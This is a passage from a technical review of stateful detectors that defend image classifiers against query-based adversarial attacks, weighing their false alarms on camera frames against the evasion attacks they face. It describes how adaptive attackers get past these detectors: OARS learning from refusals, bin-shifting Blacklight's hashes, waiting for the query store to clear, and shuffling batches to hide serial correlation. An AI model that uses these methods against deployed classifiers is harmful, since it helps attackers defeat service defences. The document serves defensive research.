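In Wang and colleagues' tests, which covered six attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, adaptive attacks never succeeded against AdvQDet. Against the three earlier designs, they succeeded on average 86% of the time for Chen and colleagues' detector, 87% for Blacklight and 86% for PIHA. The figure for Chen and colleagues' detector comes from CIFAR-10 alone, because its encoder works only on the dataset it was trained for. The adaptive strategy came from Feng, Hooda and colleagues, who had argued in 2023 that stateful defences were not yet secure.

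Blacklight first flagged one of these attacks on CIFAR-10 after an average of 7.28 queries, yet every attempt eventually succeeded. The speed of the first detection is therefore a poor measure of security on its own. An operator also needs to know how many of the later queries the detector blocks.

The designers of the earlier detectors had also run adaptive tests. Chen and colleagues concluded that attackers could weaken their detector but not defeat it completely, and Li, Shan and colleagues reported that none of their strongest attacks succeeded when all of Blacklight's protections were active. Other researchers then designed attacks that showed both conclusions were too optimistic.

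AdvQDet's 0% deserves similar caution. Wang and colleagues tested it against a strategy that others had designed, which is better than relying only on their own, but Feng and colleagues published that strategy before AdvQDet existed. Wang and colleagues also tested attackers who knew which encoder AdvQDet uses, or knew every detail of the detector. In these tests they counted an attack as detected if AdvQDet flagged at least one of its first five queries, but Blacklight's record shows that flagging a query doesn't guarantee that the attack fails. It is unclear whether anyone outside the group has repeated the tests.

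Some later work examines how the queries change. *Mind the Gap: Detecting Black-box Adversarial Attacks in the Making through Query Update Analysis* (2025), which is unrelated to Liang and colleagues' paper on CLIP, studies the updates an attacker makes between queries. Query provenance analysis and Lee and colleagues' two-phase method also use information from a whole sequence of queries.

### Responding to a flagged query

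Chen and colleagues propose banning the account, either immediately or after a random number of further queries to hide from the attacker which query triggered the ban. Banning is the harshest response for a wrongly flagged user. If the false positive rate is 0.1% per query and errors are independent, a user who sends 1,000 harmless pictures has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once.

Rejecting only the flagged query is milder than banning the account, because the user loses just one answer. Li, Shan and colleagues chose this response for Blacklight, but point out that it works only if the detector flags most of the attack queries. An attacker who sends 10,000 queries still gets 400 answers if the detector flags 96% of them, and 3,600 if it flags 64%.

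Limiting how many queries a user can send slows an attack, but it also slows customers with large collections to label, and Wang and colleagues note that it alerts the attacker. Returning deliberately wrong answers could mislead an attacker, but Li, Shan and colleagues warn that this takes extra computation and record-keeping. Wrong answers would also hurt innocent users more than refusals would, because the users would have no reason to doubt them.

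When a query matches an earlier one, AdvQDet returns the earlier answer. An attacker who sends a picture and a slightly changed copy normally learns from the difference between the two answers, and repeating the first answer removes that difference. A harmless user who uploads a recompressed photograph probably still gets the right label, because the two pictures show the same thing. For ordinary photographs, a false positive therefore does much less harm than it would if the system banned the user or refused the query.

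However, the copied answer is reliable only if the match is correct. Xu and colleagues' encoders matched medical images of different patients, and a similar error here would give one patient another patient's result with no sign of the mistake. For a medical service, refusing the query or sending it to a person would be safer.

Copied answers could also spread along a chain of similar pictures. Suppose each picture's embedding is rotated 2 degrees from the previous one, always in the same direction. The twelfth picture is then 2 degrees from the eleventh but 22 degrees from the first, a cosine of about 0.93, which is below a threshold of 0.95. If the system stores each copied answer as the answer to the new picture, the first picture's label could reach the twelfth and beyond. An operator could prevent this by copying answers only from pictures that the classifier itself has labelled.

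### Why transfer attacks escape

A transfer attack runs its search on a surrogate model, so its thousands of intermediate images never reach the target's store of earlier queries. If the finished image's highest similarity to any stored image is 0.6, a detector with a threshold of 0.95 doesn't flag it. A better encoder can't help, because the detector would need to compare the finished image with the intermediate ones, which are on the attacker's computer.

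There is a partial exception when somebody has already sent the unaltered original to the service and all users share one store. The finished image may then match the original, and AdvQDet would return the original's label, which is probably correct. An operator can't rely on this, because most pictures an attacker might use won't be in the store.

Attackers can also combine the two methods by starting on a surrogate and finishing with fewer queries to the target. Zheng and colleagues found that this made the stateful detector less effective against adversarial reprogramming, though the detector still detected the attacks. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a hybrid attack triggered fewer detections than most other attacks but succeeded only 14% of the time.

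Chen and colleagues suggest combining their detector with a classifier that resists transferred adversarial images. They used ensemble adversarial training, which trains the classifier on adversarial examples made using several other networks. On CIFAR-10, this cut the success rate of a one-step transfer attack from 73.8% to 14.4%. However, it also nearly doubled the classifier's error rate on unaltered images, from 7.8% to 14.6%, which is slightly above the attack's remaining success rate.

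Wang and colleagues propose adding a detector that checks each image individually. This would address the gap left by comparing queries with earlier ones, but such detectors have a poor record against adaptive attackers, and at least one failed against transferred images.

An attacker who wants any wrong answer doesn't need to alter a picture. Chen and colleagues point out that their classifier mislabels about 8% of ordinary test images, so this attacker would need to try only about 13 different pictures, none of which would need to resemble an earlier query.

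## Telling harmless near-duplicates from attack queries

A fixed camera and an attacker can both send a classifier thousands of nearly identical images. A stateful detector looks for this similarity, so it can flag the camera as readily as the attacker. The more their similarity scores overlap, the harder it is for any rule to separate them.

### The limit on any rule that uses only the score

Let P be the distribution of scores for attack queries and Q the distribution for harmless near-duplicates. A rule that uses only the score flags every query whose score falls in some set A, such as all scores above 0.95. Its detection rate is P(A) and its false positive rate on near-duplicates is Q(A), so

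detection rate − false positive rate = P(A) − Q(A) ≤ TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(s) − Q(s)|

where the sum runs over all possible scores s. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. The best rule flags exactly the scores that are more common among attack queries. Flagging some scores at random doesn't help, because such a rule is only an average of fixed ones.

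Here is an invented example:

| Highest similarity to an earlier query | Attack queries | Harmless near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.99 | 60% | 45% |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | 30% | 35% |
| Below 0.95 | 10% | 20% |

The total variation distance is 0.15, so the detection rate of any rule based on these three bands can exceed its false positive rate by at most 15 percentage points. A threshold of 0.99 reaches this limit, detecting 60% of attack queries and flagging 45% of harmless near-duplicates. A threshold of 0.95 detects 90% of attack queries but flags 80% of harmless near-duplicates. Any rule based on these bands that detects 90% of attack queries must flag at least 75% of harmless near-duplicates.

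The limit applies only to the near-duplicates among harmless queries. If near-duplicates make up 5% of harmless queries, a rule that flags 75% of those near-duplicates flags at least 3.75% of all harmless queries. For a service that receives a million harmless queries a day, that is at least 37,500 false alarms daily.

A different encoder changes both distributions and can raise or lower the limit. But the score is computed only from the new image and the stored ones, so no encoder can separate two streams better than the best possible test on the images themselves.

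Combining the scores of many queries can make attacks easier to detect. In the example, 60% of attack queries and 45% of harmless ones score above 0.99. If the scores are independent, a rule that flags any run of 50 queries with at least 27 such scores detects about 84% of attacks and flags about 13% of harmless runs. The same limit applies to whole runs, but attack and harmless runs overlap less than single scores do. Counting high scores doesn't help if both kinds of query produce them equally often.

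### A fixed camera and a set of noisy copies

At night, frames from a car park camera may differ only by sensor noise. Suppose this noise rotates each frame's embedding 1 degree away from the noise-free embedding, in a different direction each time. Two frames are then about 1.4 degrees apart, and their cosine similarity is 0.9997. If an attacker's noise rotates the embedding by 2 degrees instead, two of the attacker's noisy copies have a cosine similarity of 0.9988. A threshold of 0.95 flags every query in both streams, so the detection rate minus the false positive rate is zero. A rule might use the small gap between 0.9988 and 0.9997, but the attacker chooses the noise and can match the camera's.

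Noisy copies of one picture are harder to classify. Many attacks begin by submitting such copies, but an engineer testing how a service handles grainy photographs might do the same. If both use the same kind and amount of random noise on the same picture, their images have the same distribution, so the total variation distance is 0 and no encoder or threshold can tell them apart. The two sets of queries start to differ only when the attacker uses the service's answers to choose the next picture.

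Designers of stateful detectors have mostly compared attack queries with unrelated pictures. Li, Shan and colleagues based Blacklight, which compares hashes, on the premise that the close similarity between attack queries "rarely exists between benign queries". They found that consecutive attack queries were on average 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of ImageNet pictures. Harmless consecutive frames from a fixed camera would probably also be much closer together than random pairs. Hooda and colleagues drew each harmless image in their toy model from its own well-separated cluster, and acknowledged that this was a best case for the defender.

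### Linking queries into a graph

Query provenance analysis, which Li, Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2024, tracks how a group of similar queries grows. The system treats each query as a node in a graph and links it to the most similar earlier query if their similarity exceeds a threshold. Each link is weighted by that similarity, which is the share of hash values the two images have in common. The researchers used PIHA's perceptual hash for colour pictures and Blacklight's hashes for handwritten digits. They started the graph with about 1,000 harmless pictures and set the threshold at the 90th percentile of the similarities among those pictures.

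In an attack, the noisy copies tend to link to the current picture and form a star around it. The attacker then moves to a new picture, which becomes the centre of another star. Each new query adds at most one link to an earlier query, so every connected group is a tree, whether it comes from an attack or a video. The groups can differ only in their size, weights and branching.

The first stage of the analysis adds up the weights of the links in each connected group. Suppose an attacker keeps the similarities down to 0.4 but needs 30 queries. Those queries form a group with 29 links and a total weight of 11.6. A photograph that someone uploads twice might form a group with one link of 0.98. An average would rank the duplicate photograph as more suspicious, but the total ranks the attack far higher.

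Grubbs's test, a standard outlier test, then checks whether the largest total is unusually high. It subtracts the mean of all the totals from the largest one and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the totals. If 19 groups have a total of 1 and one has 11.6, the result is about 4.2. This is well above the critical value, which is roughly 2.9 for 20 groups at the system's 1% significance level. The system removes the outlier and repeats the test until it finds no more outliers.

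The second stage is a small neural network that classifies each suspicious group of more than 15 queries as an attack or as harmless, based on the group's shape and weights. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained a separate network for each image collection, using harmless queries and five sequences from each attack algorithm. When they removed this stage in tests with the HSJA attack, the average false positive rate rose from practically zero to 5.29%.

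It also makes the results harder to generalise, because the network learned from the same kinds of attack that it later had to detect.

### Results on mixed traffic and on video

Li, Zhang and colleagues tested six attacks on four image collections, with attack queries making up 1% of the traffic. In a separate test, they took 100 random videos from YouTube Faces, a collection of 3,425 videos of 1,595 people, and submitted every frame as a query. They repeated this ten times.

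| Measure | Query provenance analysis | Blacklight | PIHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack queries flagged | 96% | 71% | 77% |
| Harmless queries flagged in mixed traffic | 0.04% | 0.77% | 0.17% |
| Harmless video frames flagged | 0.23% | 31.68% | 23.66% |
| Average queries to first detection | 20.2 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| Success rate of the stronger adaptive attack | 4.08% | 77.63% | 87.72% |

The video result is good evidence that the graph adds information. PIHA uses the same hash but flagged about a hundred times as many frames, so most of the improvement probably comes from the graph analysis. Li, Zhang and colleagues give the hash part of the credit because it smooths away pixel noise, so that attack queries form a dense cluster while changes in angle and lighting scatter the video frames.

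If the detection rate of 96% and the false positive rate of 0.23% held at the same settings, the total variation distance between the graphs of these attacks and these videos would be at least 0.95, compared with zero for a single score that both streams produce equally often.

A fixed camera could be more difficult than YouTube Faces, where people move and the view often changes. The video test also contained many groups of similar frames, so perhaps none stood out. If one camera sends frames to a service that otherwise receives unrelated photographs, its group could have by far the largest total. At one frame per second and an average weight of 0.5, the total would reach about 1,800 in an hour. Grubbs's test would flag the group, and only the neural network could then classify it as harmless.

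Such a camera sends 86,400 frames a day, so even a 0.23% false alarm rate would produce about 200 false alarms daily. Blacklight's rate would produce about 27,400. Li, Zhang and colleagues also don't report testing harmless noisy copies, which would form the same star as the first round of an attack.

In a test that simulated attackers working together by combining queries from four attacks, the method detected 97% of the attack queries when they all started from the same image and 94% when they started from different ones. Its false positive rate averaged below 0.1%.

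### Attacks that learn from refusals

The stronger adaptive attack in the table is oracle-guided adaptive rejection sampling (OARS), from Feng, Hooda and colleagues, which also defeated the earlier detectors in Wang and colleagues' tests. If the service refuses a noisy copy, the noise was too small, so the attacker increases it. The attacker uses a binary search to find roughly the smallest amount of noise that passes, and replaces any later query that the service refuses with a new random one. The attacker sets the size of each step towards the wrong label in the same way.

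This works well against a fixed threshold on individual similarities. In one example with the NES attack, 97.40% of the queries got past Blacklight and 98.66% got past PIHA, and the attack succeeded after about 3,000 queries against each. The attack stopped without succeeding after 614 queries against query provenance analysis. No individual similarity exceeded the usual detection threshold, but the group's total kept rising.

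The graph method did worst on CIFAR-10, where OARS versions of the Square and QEBA attacks succeeded 20% and 18% of the time. Li, Zhang and colleagues explain that these attacks sometimes succeed within ten queries, before the group is large enough for the network to classify.

OARS was designed to defeat detectors that compare individual queries, so the average success rate of 4.08% doesn't show how well the method would work against an attacker who targets the graph. Such an attacker could add queries that change a group's shape until the network misclassifies it as a video, or try to split one attack into several small groups. The published tests covered neither approach, though splitting an attack is difficult because useful queries must stay close to the current picture.

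### Serial correlation in the model's confidence

Cosine similarity measures how far an embedding has turned but not whether it has moved towards a decision boundary, which the classifier's outputs can show. During an attack, the classifier's confidence in the original label tends to change gradually as the attacker uses each answer to choose later queries. Lee and colleagues (2026) look for this pattern with a two-phase method.

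In the first phase, the system groups similar images using hashes. Lee and colleagues define two images as similar if any small region of one closely matches a region of the other. Checking every pair of regions would take too long, so the system samples 45 or 75 regions per image, depending on the collection. It groups colour values into bins 80 wide, compared with 50 for Blacklight, and adds a secret offset and random rounding.

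The randomness makes it harder for an attacker to target the hashes, but Lee and colleagues found a simple way to do so against Blacklight. They picked one random value in each stretch of the image that Blacklight hashes and raised or lowered it by a full bin. With high probability, this changed every hash while barely affecting the picture, and the Boundary attack modified in this way produced adversarial examples without being detected.

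The second phase starts once a group has at least 15 queries. The system takes the label it gave to the first query and lists its confidence in that label for each query, in order of arrival. This also works on a service that returns only labels, since the operator can still see the confidence. The Ljung–Box test then measures whether each value depends on earlier ones:

Q = n(n + 2) Σ rₖ² / (n − k)

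Here n is the number of queries, rₖ is the correlation between confidences k places apart, and the sum runs over one or more values of k. If there is no serial correlation, Q approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives the probability of a value at least as high by chance (the p-value). Lee and colleagues flag the group if the p-value is below 0.025.

Suppose the confidence falls by 0.01 from each query to the next, from 0.90 to 0.76 over 15 queries. The correlation between neighbouring values, r₁, is 0.8. Using only this correlation, Q is 15 × 17 × 0.64/14, or about 11.7, and the p-value is about 0.0006, so the system flags the group. If the same 15 values arrived in random order, r₁ would usually be near zero and the group would pass.

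Lee and colleagues chose the 0.025 threshold using the Square attack and random pictures. On sequences of 15 queries, the test detected every attack and flagged 2% of the harmless sequences, close to the 2.5% expected by chance. An earlier method they mention flags a sequence if the classifier's two highest probabilities are often nearly equal, a sign that the queries lie close to a decision boundary. They argue that this method detects attacks late, because an attacker who has reached the boundary has almost succeeded.

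### Reading the two-phase results

The main experiment hid the first 50 queries of an attack among 5,000 pictures from an ordinary collection and 2,000 camera stills. On ImageNet, the averages over five attacks were:

| Detector | Reported detection rate | Reported "false positive rate" |
|---|---|---|
| Two-phase method | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Blacklight, default settings | 0.91 | 0.42 |
| Blacklight, tuned by Lee and colleagues | 0.54 | 0.00 |

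Lee and colleagues define the figure in the last column as the share of flagged queries that are harmless, which is 1 minus the precision, not the usual false positive rate. If a detector flags all 50 attack queries and 6% of its alarms are false, it has flagged about three harmless queries out of 7,000, a false positive rate of about 0.05%. Like precision, their figure depends on how much of the traffic is harmless.

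The paper also defines the detection rate inconsistently. For this experiment, it defines the rate as the share of flagged queries that belong to an attack, but then the two columns would have to add up to 1, and they don't. The first column is probably the share of attack queries detected, which is how the paper defines the rate elsewhere.

Another problem is that Lee and colleagues shuffled the camera stills but kept the attack queries in order. Shuffling removes most of the serial correlation that real video might have, which makes the second phase's task much easier.

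Another experiment avoids both problems. It used separate sequences of 50 queries, including successive camera stills, and counted how many of 100 sequences each detector flagged. Each cell lists the CIFAR-10 count first and the ImageNet count second.

| Type of sequence | Two-phase method | Blacklight | Tuned Blacklight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 53 / 41 |
| Random pictures | 0 / 0 | 0 / 18 | 0 / 0 |
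| Noisy copies of one picture | 0 / 0 | 97 / 76 | 0 / 0 |
| Successive camera stills | 0 / 0 | 100 / 96 | 0 / 0 |

Default Blacklight's detection rate exceeded its false positive rate on camera stills by only 0 and 4 percentage points, so it barely distinguished attacks from stills. The tuned version widened the gaps to 53 and 41 points. Some of these attack sequences must therefore have contained closer matches than the stills did, and similarity alone could partly separate the two. The two-phase method separated them completely.

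This is the best available evidence that the order of a model's outputs can help, but the sample is small. With no false alarms in 100 sequences, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3%. A camera that sends one frame per second produces 1,728 sequences of 50 frames a day, so a 3% rate would mean about 52 false alarms a day.

The zeros are also lower than expected. If all 400 sequences of noisy copies and stills had reached the second phase, the Ljung–Box test should have flagged about ten by chance. Perhaps many didn't pass the first phase, in which case the zeros are only weak evidence of how well the second phase works.

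Other cameras may produce more serial correlation. A classifier's confidence in "car" could decline steadily for an hour as dusk falls, and a lorry crossing the scene could change it over many consecutive frames. Lee and colleagues took their stills from research on "auto-regressive visual processes", models in which each video frame depends on earlier ones. Longer sequences make the test more sensitive. If the test uses only neighbouring values, r₁ must exceed about 0.53 to trigger an alarm with 15 queries, 0.31 with 50 and 0.10 with 500. A system that keeps long histories could therefore flag a camera for a slight drift in confidence.

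The evidence on adaptive attackers covers only the first phase. OARS versions of two attacks never succeeded against that phase within 50,000 queries. The same attacks beat Blacklight 35% and 55% of the time on ImageNet, but never on CIFAR-10. Li, Zhang and colleagues reported that the two attacks beat Blacklight 82% and 98% of the time on CIFAR-10, so Lee and colleagues' versions may have been weaker there.

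An attacker who knows about the second phase could try to hide the serial correlation. Many attacks need a batch of answers before they choose the next image, and the order within a batch doesn't matter. The attacker could shuffle each batch or mix in noisy copies of the original image. This would require extra queries, but it might require fewer than making the images less similar.

### The cost of waiting for more queries

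Sequence methods need several queries to collect evidence. Query provenance analysis first detected attacks after about 20 queries on average, and the two-phase method after fewer than 20 on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. That is early in an attack that needs thousands of queries, but in Wang and colleagues' tests the Square attack needed only 17 on average on CIFAR-10, so it could often finish before it was detected.

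Waiting also helps an attacker, because detectors usually clear their store periodically, often daily, to save space. The attacker can stop at the first refusal, wait for the store to clear and continue from the same point. Li, Shan and colleagues tested this against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, and the fastest attack, HSJA, needed 1,092 resets, or about three years. Blacklight allowed only about one query per day before it refused the next.

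Li, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the same tactic would take 333 days against query provenance analysis. They divide the average length of an attack, 6,721 queries, by the 20.2 queries it can send before detection. However, the result varies widely between attacks. On CIFAR-10, HSJA needed 1,246 queries and the system first detected it after 19.3, which gives about 65 days. The SurFree attack needed only 167 queries and could send 45.2 before detection, so it would take about four days. These estimates are rough because they divide averages, but they show that a lower false positive rate can come with a real loss of security.

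Keeping the store for longer would slow these attacks, but it would also take more space and give harmless pictures more time to form large groups.

### From hashes to embedding cosines

Every test of both methods used hashes, so we can only infer that the results apply to penultimate-layer cosine similarity. There seem to be few published measurements of this similarity for video frames or bursts of photographs. Chen and colleagues did use embeddings, but their false positive rate of 0.1% assumes varied pictures in random order, and they note that a practical system may need a lower rate.

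A fixed camera would probably have a false positive rate much higher than 0.1% with the detector. After the camera had sent 50 frames, the average distance from the next frame to its 50 nearest neighbors would be very small, so the detector would flag it. If the camera sent one frame per second, the service would ban its account in less than a minute.

Embeddings may produce more false matches on video than hashes do. Sensor noise can change many of Blacklight's hashes, which may be why Blacklight left about two-thirds of the YouTube frames unmatched. An encoder that ignores noise and small changes in lighting should match more of them. It could also remove the difference that Li, Zhang and colleagues rely on, which is that attack queries cluster more densely than video frames.

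The graph method needs only a similarity for each pair of images, so an operator could use cosine similarity instead of the share of matching hashes. But most links would have weights close to 1, so the total weight would mainly reflect the number of queries in a group, and detection would depend more on the group's shape. The operator would also need to choose a new threshold for links and retrain the neural network.

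The second phase of Lee and colleagues' method should transfer more easily, because it uses the classifier's confidence rather than the hashes. An operator could group queries by cosine similarity and apply the same test to each group. A detector that stores penultimate-layer embeddings could also check whether successive embeddings move in a consistent direction, which their pairwise cosines don't show directly. This is plausible, but neither study tested it.

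A useful experiment would be to send successive frames, bursts, noisy copies and real attacks to the same encoder, keep each stream in order, and report the detection rate for attacks and a separate false positive rate for each harmless stream. Comparing the score distributions would also let the operator estimate the total variation limit.

### Returning the stored answer

An operator who can't reliably tell harmless near-duplicates from attack queries can still reduce the harm from false alarms. AdvQDet, which compares tuned CLIP embeddings, returns the stored answer to the matching earlier query when it flags a new one. For a fixed camera, this is much better than refusing every flagged frame. If the correct label changes in only 1% of those frames, the stored answer is wrong 1% of the time, while refusing leaves all of them without an answer.

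But that 1% may include the frames that matter most. A camera watching an empty car park is meant to detect people. If a person takes up only a small part of the picture, the cosine similarity with the previous frame could stay above 0.95, and the service would return "empty" again. As with the mismatched medical images, a refusal would be safer because it makes the failure visible.

Returning a stored answer also gives an attacker less information than refusing the query. OARS depends on detecting which queries have been flagged, and a repeated label doesn't reveal this clearly because most images close to the original have the same label. A service that returns confidence scores reveals more, since identical scores for two different images suggest that the detector matched them. An attacker can also submit an image they expect to be labeled differently and check whether the old label comes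 back.

The service could base its response on the strength of the evidence. It might only return a stored answer after a single close match, and reserve refusals and bans for sequences that also have a suspicious graph or serial correlation. This would protect the service during the first 15 or 20 queries without banning every camera that sends near-identical frames.

However, the combination could weaken the later evidence. The classifier would have to keep labelling flagged images privately, because the repeated answers would not show any trend in its confidence. Even then, the trend may never appear, because an attacker who receives the same answer each time can't move steadily towards the boundary. The service would have blocked the attack's progress but might still be unable to tell the attacker from the engineer with the grainy photographs.
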